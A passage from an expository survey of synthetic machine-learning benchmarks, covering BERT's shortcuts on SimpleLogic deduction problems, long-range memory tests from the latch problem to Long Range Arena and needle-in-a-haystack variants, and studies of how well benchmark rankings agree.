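| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |

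Training BERT on both samples together did not solve the problem. It scored 95.6 per cent at depth 6 on new problems from the mixture, but 55.2 per cent when Zhang and colleagues adjusted Label-Priority so that true statements tended to have more alternative proofs.

*Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024) repeated the main experiment and found the same pattern. Averaged over all depths, its BERT networks scored about 98.5 per cent on the sample they were trained on. On a different sample, they scored 84.7 per cent after training on Rule-Priority and 75.0 per cent after training on Label-Priority. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann, 2022) similarly found that Transformers did well on other generated inference problems but seemed to overfit to superficial patterns.

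### A set of weights that solves every problem

Zhang and colleagues showed that BERT can represent the right procedure. They chose its weights by hand so that it carries out forward chaining, which means applying every rule whose conditions are already established, adding the conclusions to the facts, and repeating.

The first layer of the network rearranges the text so that each rule's conditions and conclusion are stored together, each with a number for "proved" or "not proved". Each later layer performs one round of chaining. Attention lets every condition find places where the same adjective is a fact or a conclusion, and copy the number from there. The copied number is at least 0.8 if the adjective has been proved and at most 0.2 if not. For a rule with conditions a, b and c, the layer then computes

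conclusion = 10 × [max(0, a + b + c − 2.3) − max(0, a + b + c − 2.4)]

If all three conditions hold, their values sum to at least 2.4 and the formula gives exactly 1. If any condition fails, the sum is at most 2.2 and the formula gives 0. Rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy ones that are always true.

With these weights, the standard 12-layer BERT solved every SimpleLogic problem up to depth 10, so its failures after training weren't due to a lack of capacity. The construction does not show that training on examples could produce such weights.

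### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

According to Zhang and colleagues, BERT instead learned to use statistical features, which are properties of a problem that correlate with its answer, such as the number of rules.

A small example shows where the correlation comes from. Suppose the only adjectives are "kind", "tall" and "rich", Alice is kind, and the question is whether she is rich. There are six possible rules with one condition, such as "If kind, then tall". Alice is rich if the problem includes either "If kind, then rich" or both "If kind, then tall" and "If tall, then rich". Counting every possible set of rules gives the following.

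| Number of rules | Possible sets | Sets in which Alice is rich | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

If each number of rules is equally common, a system that answers "true" whenever there are at least three rules will be right about 79 per cent of the time, without reading any of them. This unintended shortcut exists because, without negation, an extra rule can complete a proof but never invalidate one, so more rules make a true answer more likely.

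In the Rule-Priority sample, the answer was "true" for about half of the problems with 38 rules and 92.7 per cent of those with 80. More facts also make "true" more likely, and longer rules make it less likely because a rule applies only if all its conditions hold.

To find out whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced Rule-Priority sample in which half the problems were true for every number of rules up to 80. At depth 6, BERT trained on the original sample scored 95.5 per cent on original problems and 88.3 on balanced ones. They say that only reliance on the number of rules can explain the drop, which is slightly too strong. A network trained on the balanced sample also scored 2.6 points lower on balanced problems, so they seem to be somewhat harder in themselves. Balancing may also have weakened other features that correlate with the number of rules. But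 training on the balanced sample raised the depth-6 score on Label-Priority problems from 57.3 to 68.1 per cent, which is good evidence that the shortcut had been hurting performance.

It also left other features that predicted the answer. Among Rule-Priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8 per cent were true. Restricting these to a narrow range of average fact and rule length raised the share to 97.5 per cent, and also requiring exactly 58 rules raised it to 99.1. Balancing that last group by discarding true problems would require generating about 56 times as many problems. Features can also combine in unforeseen ways, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing them all is infeasible.

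Discarding problems is inefficient, though. If a designer instead includes equal numbers of true and false questions about the same facts and rules, no property of the facts and rules alone can predict the answer. RuleTaker already did this, and the later benchmark *RobustLR* (2022) uses negation to balance the answers within each set of rules. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a generator that produces questions about which of several conclusions follows from one set of rules, which has the same effect. But features that depend on the question remain, such as how many rules end in the adjective it asks about. The conclusion that some features will always remain therefore seems right, even if the simplest ones are easier to remove than the study suggests.

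### Partial reasoning

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason, because a correct procedure would work on both samples. The two samples share their vocabulary, templates and size limits, so unfamiliar material is a less plausible explanation for BERT's failure than in most tests of this kind. The conclusion holds if "reasoning" means a procedure that works for the whole class of problems.

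BERT may still have learned some deduction. After training on Rule-Priority, it scored at least 99.3 per cent on Label-Priority problems up to depth 2, and 96.0 per cent at depth 3. Simply counting rules is unlikely to produce such scores, because the relation between the number of rules and the answer differs between the samples. BERT may well have made short deductions properly and guessed from statistical features when the proof was longer.

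The network trained on Label-Priority seems to have learned much less. On Rule-Priority problems it scored 66.9 per cent at depth 1 and 53.0 at depth 2, but 69.2 at depth 6. A system that could make short deductions should do best on the shallow problems. Enström and colleagues noticed that the correct answer is more often "false" at greater depths, and that one of their own networks had learned to answer "false" too often. A similar bias might explain the rise.

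A network trained to write out a whole proof before answering still did badly when tested on a different sample from the one it was trained on, scoring 75.2 per cent in one direction and 80.6 per cent in the other. In another system, the network only picked the next applicable rule, and a program applied the rule and updated the facts. This system scored at least 99.8 per cent on every combination of training and test sample. The network had evidently learned the single step well, but the program chained the steps together.

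Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence, in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, that one network can contain both a proper procedure and a shortcut. They trained small Transformers to identify which points in a graph are joined by a path. This task is similar to chaining rules with one condition each, except that the links run both ways. A two-layer Transformer was almost perfect on new random graphs but got almost no graph completely right when the points formed two separate chains.

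Ye and colleagues showed that the learned weights of a simplified Transformer split into two parts. One follows links from point to point. The other counts each point's links and predicts that two well-connected points are joined, which is usually true in random graphs. With L layers, the first part can follow paths of up to 3^L links, or nine for two layers. Longer paths in the training data strengthen the counting part, because the first part can't follow them to the end. When the researchers removed graphs with paths that were too long, the simplified network relied almost entirely on following links, and an ordinary Transformer trained the same way could handle the separate chains.

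So a model that fails on a new sample may still be combining reasoning with statistical cues, and the training data can change the proportions. This explanation doesn't fit BERT's failure, though, because the hand-built weights show that BERT had the capacity to solve all of SimpleLogic. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) also identified a working search algorithm inside a trained Transformer, but found that larger graphs made the task harder to learn and that larger models did not help.

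### Reasoning models on generated logic

Reasoning models can write down intermediate conclusions, which BERT could not do. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy et al., 2025) tested several language models, without training them on the task, on two sets of 3,600 SimpleLogic-style problems up to depth 11. One set used ordinary adjectives, and the other replaced them with random strings, as in "Batman is a#d}".

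| Model | Ordinary words (%) | Random strings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 (no extended reasoning) | 64 | 65 |

GPT-5's result is the strongest evidence so far that a language model can do this kind of deduction. Statistical features almost never determine the answer, so a system that relied on them would have made some mistakes in 7,200 problems. Claude's drop may reflect reliance on familiar words, but strings of punctuation could also be harder to process, as with the symbols in the ARC test of GPT-5.2. Roy and colleagues also counted a response as "false" if it still failed after five retries.

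Models did worse on larger problems. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of clauses such as "either Ann is on the blue team or Bob is on the red team" and asked whether all the clauses could be true together. In one family of puzzles, they can never all be true, because a chain of implications leads from some statement to its opposite and back again. As the number of clauses grew from 5 to 100, Qwen3-Next's accuracy fell from 100 to 76.7 per cent and GPT-OSS's from 91.7 to 40.0.

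None of the puzzles in this family has a solution, so these scores partly reflect which answer a model prefers when it is unsure. A reasoning model from the Phi family fell from 95 per cent to zero on the largest puzzles, where random guessing would have been right half the time. On a set of 10-clause puzzles that do have solutions, a Llama model correctly answered every time that a solution existed, but the solution it gave was valid in only 1.7 per cent of cases.

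A decline in performance as puzzles get larger is, by itself, weak evidence that a model lacks the right procedure. Es-sebbani and colleagues have better evidence. Performance changed sharply when they altered a puzzle's logical structure but kept surface statistics such as its size fixed. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that models look for quick ways to eliminate answer choices, which works only on small logic problems, and overlook necessary statements among irrelevant ones. Most of these results come from models that newer ones have surpassed, and the open models Es-sebbani and colleagues tested were not the strongest available in 2026.

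Developers also use generated logic problems to train reasoning models, rewarding each correct final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyses this training on a task where the model has to follow a chain to its end. Rewarding only the final answer can teach a Transformer to follow the chain one step at a time, but only if the training data includes enough simple problems.

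## Tests of long-range memory

SimpleLogic problems are short texts that are difficult because of the number of deductions they require. In tests of long-range memory, the question is simple, but the necessary information appears hundreds or thousands of steps before the answer. These tests are meant to measure whether a system can use information from far back in a sequence. Several standard ones from the 1990s turned out to be so easy that a program could solve them by choosing a network's weights at random.

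### Guessing the weights

Recurrent networks had trouble with long delays because the error signal used in training can fade as it travels back from the final answer through the sequence. Each step multiplies the signal by a factor that depends on the weights. If the factor is 0.9, less than 0.003 per cent of the signal is left after 100 steps, so the network learns almost nothing about its early inputs.

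In the latch problem, a sequence starts with 1 or −1 and continues with random noise around zero. At the end, the network has to report which value came first. A single unit is enough:

x_t = tanh(w·x_{t−1} + v·u_t + b)

Here u_t is the current input, x_t is the unit's state, and tanh keeps the state between −1 and 1. If v is positive and larger than b, the first input pushes the state towards its own sign. If w is positive and large compared with v and b, the state then stays there despite the noise, and the exact values hardly matter.

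*Guessing Can Outperform Many Long Time Lag Algorithms* (Schmidhuber and Hochreiter, 1996) reported that random guessing solved many problems with long time lags faster than the methods researchers had tested on them. *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing* (Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio, 1999) gives fuller results. Bengio had helped to introduce some of the methods that guessing outperformed. The guessing program picks every weight in a network at random between −100 and 100, then tests the network on 100 training sequences. It repeats this until a network classifies all of them correctly.

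Guessing solved the latch problem in 22 attempts on average. In a simpler version, the program sets only w and the two starting values, and getting their signs right is almost enough. One of the eight combinations of signs works, so guessing should take about eight attempts. It took six, whereas Bengio and colleagues had reported 1,600 trials for several methods.

The parity problem requires a network to tell whether a sequence of 1s and −1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. The answer depends on every element, but the network needs to store only one bit and flip it at each 1. The table also includes the two-sequence problem, which is related to the latch problem, and three of Tomita's grammars, which are simple rules for strings of two symbols.

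| Problem | Earlier methods (trials or sequences) | Random guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Latch, simpler version | 1,600 | 6 |
| Two-sequence, class given by the first value | | 718 |
| Two-sequence, class given by the first three values | 2,900 | 68,000 |
| Parity, no noise | 3,400, with 12% errors | 2,906 |
| Parity, with noise | similar | 41,400 |
| Tomita grammar 1 | 23,000–46,000 | 182 |
| Tomita grammar 2 | 77,000–200,000 | 1,511 |
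| Tomita grammar 4 | 46,000–210,000 | 13,833 |

The sequences used for guessing were 500 to 600 steps long, usually longer than those in the earlier work. With a different arrangement of connections, guessing solved the noiseless parity problem in 250 attempts. The units in the table don't match exactly, because one guess may require running the network on several sequences. But a wrong guess usually fails within the first few sequences, so the mismatch is unlikely to reverse the larger differences.

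The result for the two-sequence problem changed when the class depended on more than one value. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, claimed that guessing beat the earlier methods in every respect. They had tested the version in which the first value alone gives the class, and noted that the earlier study had not specified how many values did. According to the 1999 study, the earlier study had used three. Guessing then needs about 68,000 attempts, because the network must recognize a pattern as well as store the result. Noise similarly made parity harder to solve by guessing. So guessing works when many weight settings solve the problem, and fails when the weights have to be precise or there are too many of them.

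The guessed networks did have long-range memory, since they classified at least 99 per cent of new sequences correctly and could do so only by holding a bit for 500 steps. The benchmarks were meant to show that a *learning method* could find such networks, and the guessing results undermine that conclusion. If random guessing finds such a network easily, a method's finding one after thousands of trials is not evidence that the method can overcome the fading error signal.

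### Harder tasks for the LSTM

*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) sets two conditions for a proper test of long-range memory. Every training sequence must have a long delay, because many earlier methods learned from short sequences and then generalized to long ones. The task must also be too complex for random guessing to solve quickly.

One task in "Long Short-Term Memory" has only two training sequences, which differ in their first and last symbols and are identical in between. To predict the last symbol, the network has to remember the first. A standard training method for recurrent networks succeeded in 78 per cent of runs with a delay of 4 steps and in none with a delay of 10. The LSTM succeeded in every run with a delay of 100 steps, after about 5,000 sequences. It also learned the hardest version, which has hundreds of distracting symbols in random order and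 a delay of at least 1,000 steps.

In the adding problem, a network reads one random number between −1 and 1 at each step. Two of the numbers are marked, and at the end the network has to output their sum, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An answer counts as correct if it is within 0.04 of the target. Always answering 0.5 would be right about 15 per cent of the time. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* reports that the LSTM never got more than 3 of 2,560 test sequences wrong. It needed 74,000 training sequences when the sequences were at least 100 steps long, and 853,000 when they were at least 1,000 steps long.

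Random guessing failed on the adding problem because the network has to store a number precisely for hundreds of steps. The probabilistic method that had done well on parity could not solve it either, because that method has only a limited number of distinct states. The adding problem was therefore a much better test than the latch problem. But the LSTM's designers chose it, and it suits their network, whose memory cell adds each new input to a stored value that otherwise stays constant. A perfect score shows that the LSTM can learn to carry a number over a long delay, but not that it can understand a long document.

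### The Long Range Arena

By 2020, most researchers had moved from LSTMs to Transformers. A Transformer compares every position in its input with every other, and the computation this takes grows with the square of the input's length. Researchers therefore proposed many variants that needed less computation, and tested each on different tasks. *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) introduced a common benchmark of six tasks for these variants, usually called LRA.

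Three tasks use generated data. ListOps consists of nested operations on digits, such as taking a maximum or a median, in sequences of up to 2,000 symbols. Pathfinder shows two circles and several dashed lines in a 32 × 32 image, and the system must decide whether a line joins the circles. Path-X is the same task with a 128 × 128 image. The other three use collected data: deciding whether a film review is positive, whether one scientific paper cites another, and which of ten kinds of object a small photograph shows. The system receives text one character at a time and images one pixel at a time, which makes the sequences long.

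The ordinary Transformer averaged 54 per cent on the first five tasks. BigBird, the best of the more efficient variants, averaged 55, and none of the models learned anything on Path-X. Differences this small make the ranking unreliable. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) recalculated the top three for different selections of tasks and found that the order kept changing. Without ListOps, for instance, the Sparse Transformer takes first place by only about 0.02 points.

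Tay and colleagues also tried to verify that their tasks required distant information. For each task, they measured the average distance over which their best ordinary Transformer attended. The distances were large, and they concluded that a Transformer has to go beyond local information. But a model may attend to distant positions without needing them for the task. The Transformer they measured also did not do very well on some of the tasks, scoring 57 per cent on the citation task, where guessing scores 50. Tay and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a better model might need only shorter distances.

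### State-space models and pretraining

In 2022, Gu and colleagues' S4 raised the average on all six tasks to 86 per cent, including 96 on Path-X. S4 is a state-space model, a kind of recurrent network whose memory follows a simple linear rule:

x_n = A·x_{n−1} + B·u_n

y_n = C·x_n

Here u_n is the input, x_n is the memory and y_n is the output. Substituting the first equation into itself shows that an input from k steps ago contributes C·A^k·B times its value to the output. If the memory were a single number and A were 0.99, an input would keep about 37 per cent of its weight after 100 steps and almost none after 1,000. S4 uses a larger memory, with starting values chosen so that its weights decay slowly.

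The gap between S4 and Transformers on LRA became a main argument for new architectures. *Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023) showed that much of the gap came from how researchers had trained the models. Tay and colleagues had excluded pretraining because they reasonably wanted to separate the effect of an architecture from the effect of extra data. Amos and colleagues also avoided extra data by pretraining only on each task's own training set. They hid some of the symbols in each sequence, trained the model to fill them in, and then trained it on the task as usual.

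| Model | ListOps | Reviews | Citations | Photographs | Pathfinder | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2020 | 36.4 | 64.3 | 57.5 | 42.4 | 71.4 | failed |
| Similar size, pretrained | 59.8 | 89.3 | 88.6 | 74.2 | 88.5 | 87.7 |
| Larger Transformer | 47.9 | 79.1 | 82.3 | 75.0 | 76.6 | 84.7 |
| Larger Transformer, pretrained | 61.5 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 86.0 | 94.2 | 93.0 |
| S4 | 59.6 | 86.8 | 90.9 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 96.4 |
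| S4, pretrained | 61.3 | 90.3 | 88.7 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 96.9 |

The larger pretrained Transformer averaged 86.2 per cent, compared with 86.1 for the original S4 and 86.8 for S4 with pretraining. More than half of the gain over the original Transformer, which averaged 54 per cent, came from making the model larger and encoding positions better. These changes raised the average to 74 per cent without any pretraining. Amos and colleagues also checked that the benefit of pretraining remained when both kinds of model received the same amount of computation.

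The Transformer's original scores were therefore a poor measure of its ability to use distant information. S4 still had an advantage on the longest inputs. On a version of Pathfinder with 256 × 256 images (65,536 pixels), pretraining raised S4's score from 68 to 87 per cent, while the Transformer needed too much computation to run. Even on the smaller Path-X images, the Transformer processed pixels in blocks of 4,096, and each block could attend only to itself and its neighbours.

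### How much of the score needs distant context

Transformers had scored badly for lack of pretraining, but this did not show whether the tasks needed long-range memory. In *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) tested this with a convolutional network in which each layer combines a position only with nearby ones. With four layers that each reach 2 positions in either direction, information can travel at most 8 positions each way.

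The table shows accuracy in per cent for different reaches. MEGA, which combines attention with a decaying average, was the best model on LRA at the time.

| Reach per layer | Reviews | Citations | ListOps | Photographs | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.0 | 90.3 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 51.8 |
| 5 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 51.6 |
| 15 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 52.9 | 79.8 | 51.2 |
| 30 | 85.4 | 89.0 | 52.7 | 83.6 | 72.3 |
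| MEGA, no limit | 90.4 | 91.3 | 63.1 | 90.4 | 96.0 |

The result for reviews is the most damaging to the benchmark, because the network scores within two points of MEGA even though it can't work out how a remark at the start of a review changes the meaning of one at the end. A reach of 2 gives it a window of 17 characters, enough for a word like "excellent" and part of the next, in a review that may have thousands. It can presumably still use words from anywhere in the review, since it has to combine these windows into one verdict.

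The evidence is weaker for the other tasks. On ListOps, models with short windows score well above the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten digits, probably because the operations make some answers more likely than others. For example, the maximum of ten random digits is 9 about 65 per cent of the time. These models still score 10 points below MEGA.

Pathfinder mostly does require long-range memory. A network with a reach of 30 achieves only about half of MEGA's improvement over guessing, which scores 50 per cent. Miralles-González and colleagues give the network's score as 75 per cent of MEGA's, and say that a reach of 30 comes fairly close to the best results on every task. Each row of the image takes up 32 positions in the sequence, so with six layers and a reach of 30, information can travel fewer than six rows up or down. The network can therefore combine information from about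 11 of the image's 32 rows, and many paths presumably extend beyond that. Miralles-González and colleagues do recognize that Pathfinder relies least on nearby information, and they recommend generated tasks like it for future benchmarks.

They also trained Transformers with more varied data, for example by shuffling the numbers within each ListOps operation, which does not change the answer. These Transformers averaged 85.7 per cent on the five tasks, against MEGA's 86.3. A convolution with no built-in decay did as well as the state-space models when trained in the same way. They explain these results by arguing that the state-space designs learned these particular tasks from less data, partly by favouring nearby positions. Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers*, provide some support for this. They improved a Transformer's LRA scores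 by building in a preference for smoothness and for nearby positions, even though LRA is meant to test distant connections.

Researchers still use LRA. *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (2025) presents a state-space model that outperforms many others on it, and treats the result as evidence of better long-range processing. The new design did not make the model worse at language tasks, but this is a weaker result than an improvement would have been.

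### Needles in haystacks

Language models that could read whole books needed a different kind of test. In 2023, Greg Kamradt hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park in a long collection of essays, then asked models about the best thing to do in San Francisco. He varied the length of the text and the position of the sentence to map where a model failed to retrieve it. The method became known as the needle-in-a-haystack test.

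Models could also fail this test for reasons other than poor memory. Anthropic found that its Claude 2.1 scored 27 per cent on a version of the test, apparently because the model tended not to answer from a sentence that did not belong in the document. The score rose to 98 per cent when Anthropic started the model's answer with a phrase about the most relevant sentence in the text. Newer models soon scored close to 100 per cent without this help. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro found more than 99 per cent of needles in texts of up to a million tokens.

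Hsieh and colleagues at Nvidia built RULER in 2024 to test abilities that such scores didn't measure. Its 13 tasks include finding several needles among similar ones, following a chain of variables (one is set to a number, the next is set equal to the first, and so on), and listing the most frequent words. Nearly all the models they tested were almost perfect on the simple needle test, and developers claimed that all of them could handle at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half did well on RULER at that length. GPT-4's average fell from 96.6 per cent at 4,000 tokens to 81.2 at 128,000, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell only from 96.7 to 94.4. Both models could do the tasks in short texts, so the extra length must account for the drop.

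A simple needle also tends to share words with the question. Kamradt's question and needle both mention San Francisco, so a model can find the needle by matching words. NoLiMa (Modarressi et al., 2025) removes these shared words. For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the model must say which character has been to Dresden. To find the relevant sentence, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

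In NoLiMa, 11 of 13 models advertised as handling at least 128,000 tokens scored less than half as well on 32,000-token texts as on short ones. GPT-4o fell from 99.3 to 69.7 per cent. Because its score on short texts was nearly perfect, the drop cannot be due to missing facts or an inability to make the inference. These results are strong evidence that much of the success on simple needle tests depended on matching words.

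BABILong, by Kuratov and colleagues (2024), instead requires a model to combine several facts. It scatters the sentences of bAbI stories through passages from books and asks the original questions. Kuratov and colleagues concluded that popular language models made effective use of only 10 to 20 per cent of the text they could accept. Adding a tool that searches for relevant passages gave about 60 per cent accuracy on questions that need one fact, however long the text was, but worked badly on questions that need several. One of the necessary sentences may not mention the object in the question, as in bAbI's second task.

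Kuratov and colleagues got the best results on BABILong from small recurrent Transformers that they had trained on the task and that could handle millions of tokens. These networks may have learned to keep sentences in bAbI's short, formulaic style and ignore the rest, since that style is easy to distinguish from the surrounding prose of a novel. This filtering does use long-range memory, but it would not help in a document where the important sentences look like all the others.

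*Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (2024) tested nine models and found that they had become less sensitive to where relevant information appeared in the text. They were still sensitive to how far apart the relevant pieces were, especially in tasks that mainly required finding information.

These studies mostly concern models from 2023 to early 2025, and newer models have improved on harder tests too. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent on a test with eight needles in a million tokens, compared with 18.5 per cent for its earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that test, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. Because the needles share their wording, the model cannot pick the right one by matching words alone. However, the task only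 requires finding and copying a passage, so it does not replace NoLiMa or BABILong.

### Were the tests only overread?

Defenders of these tests can reply that each one measured a necessary part of long-range memory and was mistakenly treated as a test of the whole. This is a good defence of the latch problem and the needle test. A network that can't hold one bit for 500 steps can't hold a paragraph, and a model that can't find a plainly worded sentence in a contract is of little use for reading contracts. Passing was weak evidence of any broader ability, but a model that failed for reasons other than reluctance to answer had a serious limitation.

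The reply that a benchmark measures a necessary ability works less well for LRA. If it were true of LRA, models that scored badly should have been unable to use distant information. Transformers scored badly in 2020, but with different training the same kind of network matched S4 on LRA, and language models built on it learned to find specific facts planted in very long texts. A high score on the review task doesn't require long-range memory either, since a network with a 17-character window can nearly match the best score. Pathfinder and the harder part of ListOps are better candidates for tests of long-range processing, but averaging their scores with those from the text tasks hides whether a model's success came from such processing.

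## Whether results on synthetic tests carry over to other tests

The evidence so far mostly comes from comparing a benchmark with close variants of itself. A few studies compare many benchmarks to find out whether a method that does better on one also does better on the others. Methods mostly rank similarly across human-written tests, but their rankings on synthetic tests often differ from those rankings and from each other. Researchers have also built synthetic tests that rank methods much as human-written ones do, so artificial material is not the whole explanation for the differences.

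### Measuring agreement between benchmarks

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, call this agreement concurrence. They compare modeling approaches, each of which is an architecture together with a way of training it. An approach trains on one benchmark's training set and takes its test, then starts afresh on the next benchmark. The concurrence of two benchmarks is the correlation between the resulting scores:

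CONCUR(B₁, B₂; A, EVAL) = CORR(P₁, P₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benchmarks, A is the set of approaches, EVAL is the scoring rule, and P₁ and P₂ are the approaches' scores on each benchmark. For CORR, Liu and colleagues use either Pearson's r, which measures how close the paired scores come to a straight line, or Kendall's τ (tau), which depends only on their order. With n approaches and no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / [n(n − 1)/2]

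Both measures run from −1 to 1, and Liu and colleagues treat a τ above 0.8 as high. Suppose four models get these scores:

| Model | Human-written test | Synthetic test 1 | Synthetic test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 99 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 98 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 100 |
| D | 90 | 60 | 97 |

The four models form six pairs. Synthetic test 1 puts five pairs in the same order as the human-written test and reverses only C and D, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, and r is 0.8. Synthetic test 2 matches the human-written test's order only for A and C and for B and C, so τ = (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33, and r is −0.4. All four models have solved synthetic test 2, and differences of a point or two could easily be luck. A solved benchmark tends to have low concurrence with other benchmarks because it no longer separates the models.

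Low concurrence between two tests means that researchers who chose their methods by one test would have made different choices by the other. Concurrence does not measure validity, because two bad tests can have high concurrence if they allow the same shortcut, and good tests of unrelated abilities can have low concurrence.

### Agreement among human-written tests

Liu and colleagues ran 20 approaches from 2016 to 2020, half of them pretrained, on 32 question-answering benchmarks. In six of the benchmarks, people wrote the questions and passages. In SQuAD, the best known of these, crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages, and each answer is a stretch of the passage. The others include Natural Questions, which takes its questions from search logs; DROP, which requires arithmetic; and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts. Despite these differences, τ was above 0.8 for 10 of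 the 15 pairs of these six benchmarks, and the lowest value was 0.69, between Natural Questions and DROP.

Pretraining accounts for part of this agreement. If the ten pretrained approaches always beat the other ten, and the order within each group were random, 100 of the 190 pairs would agree and the other 90 would split about evenly between agreeing and disagreeing, giving a τ of about 0.53. But Liu and colleagues also found high agreement within each group.

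The results on bAbI were very different. In eleven of its tasks, the answer appears in the text, as it does in SQuAD. With 900 training examples per task, most approaches scored either close to 100 per cent or close to chance. On task 2, BiDAF++, which is not pretrained, scored 100 per cent, while the larger version of RoBERTa scored 39. On SQuAD, RoBERTa did better, scoring 87.0 to BiDAF++'s 69.5. With 9,000 examples per task, nearly every approach was close to perfect on most bAbI tasks. Tamari and colleagues report that, among the seven tasks they used, the highest correlation with SQuAD was 0.08.

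The small training sets can be at most part of the explanation. When Liu and colleagues cut SQuAD to 1,000 training examples, its τ with the full version was still 0.77. The reduced version kept about 10,000 evaluation questions, however, while each bAbI task had only 100.

Some of the low bAbI scores may also reflect failed training. Liu and colleagues used settings that suited SQuAD, plus five randomly chosen alternatives, because tuning every approach for every benchmark would have taken too many resources. The smaller version of SpanBERT, another pretrained model, scored 86.2 per cent on SQuAD but only 57 per cent on bAbI's task 1, even with 9,000 examples. Since a few lines of code can solve that task, bad settings seem a likelier cause of the low score than a lack of ability.

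### What a synthetic test needs in order to agree

Liu and colleagues next tried to build the simplest synthetic test whose results would agree with SQuAD's. In their test, FuzzySyntheticQA, each passage is 150 words drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 68,000, so it means nothing. The answer is one of the words in the passage. To make the question, the generator copies up to 10 words around the answer, blanks out the answer, replaces some of the other words with related ones, shuffles the words slightly and drops about a fifth. A system has to find the part of the passage that roughly matches the question.

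For the ten approaches without pretraining, the published scores on FuzzySyntheticQA and SQuAD give a τ of about 0.78. Earlier research had found that many questions in benchmarks like SQuAD can be answered by matching words between the question and the passage, and FuzzySyntheticQA rewards the same skill. The two benchmarks therefore have high concurrence even though FuzzySyntheticQA does not require the ability that a reading test is supposed to measure.

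The agreement disappeared when Liu and colleagues included pretrained approaches. The larger RoBERTa scored 0.5 per cent, while FusionNet, the best approach without pretraining, scored 64.7. Even when the team replaced the random words with real Wikipedia passages, τ for the pretrained approaches was still −0.19, so the lack of natural language was not the only problem.

Their other test, WikidataSyntheticQA, does agree with SQuAD for both groups. Its passages consist of 50 facts from Wikidata, a public database, in a form such as "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur". The question repeats one fact with an element blanked out, but with three possible changes:

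- It may use another name for the same thing, such as "The River City" for Decatur.
- It may turn the relation round, for instance from "employer" to "employee".
- It may replace a name with a category, such as "space agency" for NASA.

The published scores give a τ of about 0.86 with SQuAD over all 20 approaches. Without the alternative names, every approach scored close to 100 per cent, so the test could not rank them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the other two changes reward knowledge that pretrained models already have. That is plausible, but they did not check it by removing those changes one at a time.

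Their results suggest that a synthetic test doesn't need grammatical sentences, but must be hard enough to separate the methods and must reward something that also helps on the human-written test. Tamari and colleagues obtained a similar result from bAbI's own toy world. Their recombined seven-task test had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with SQuAD and a τ of 0.78. Pretrained models did much better than the others on both tests, which probably explains a good part of the agreement. Even so, the original tasks did not show that gap at all.

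### Eighteen splits of four datasets

In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) checked whether tests meant to measure the same ability, compositional generalization, agree with each other. They used four datasets. SCAN and COGS are synthetic, and COGS asks a system to translate generated English sentences into logical formulas. GeoQuery and Spider contain human-written questions that a system has to turn into database queries. The study split these datasets into training and test sets in 18 ways, four of them ordinary random splits.

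The six approaches were two kinds of LSTM, a Transformer, the pretrained models T5 and BART, and Neural-BTG, a model built for compositional tasks. The table gives mean values of τ.

| Splits compared | Mean concurrence |
|---|---|
| All 153 pairs | 0.22 |
| Both human-written | 0.54 |
| Both synthetic | 0.22 |
| One human-written, one synthetic | 0.19 |
| Same dataset, different kind of split | 0.38 |
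| Different datasets, same kind of split | 0.32 |
| The same split, in different training runs | 0.76 |

Only 10 of the 153 pairs reached Sun and colleagues' threshold of 0.7, and seven of those were between human-written splits. The source of the data seemed to matter slightly more than the kind of split. Sun and colleagues also compared length splits in all four datasets, which should rank the models in much the same way if they measure one general ability. The six pairs had a mean τ of 0.16, and the τ for SCAN and COGS was 0.01.

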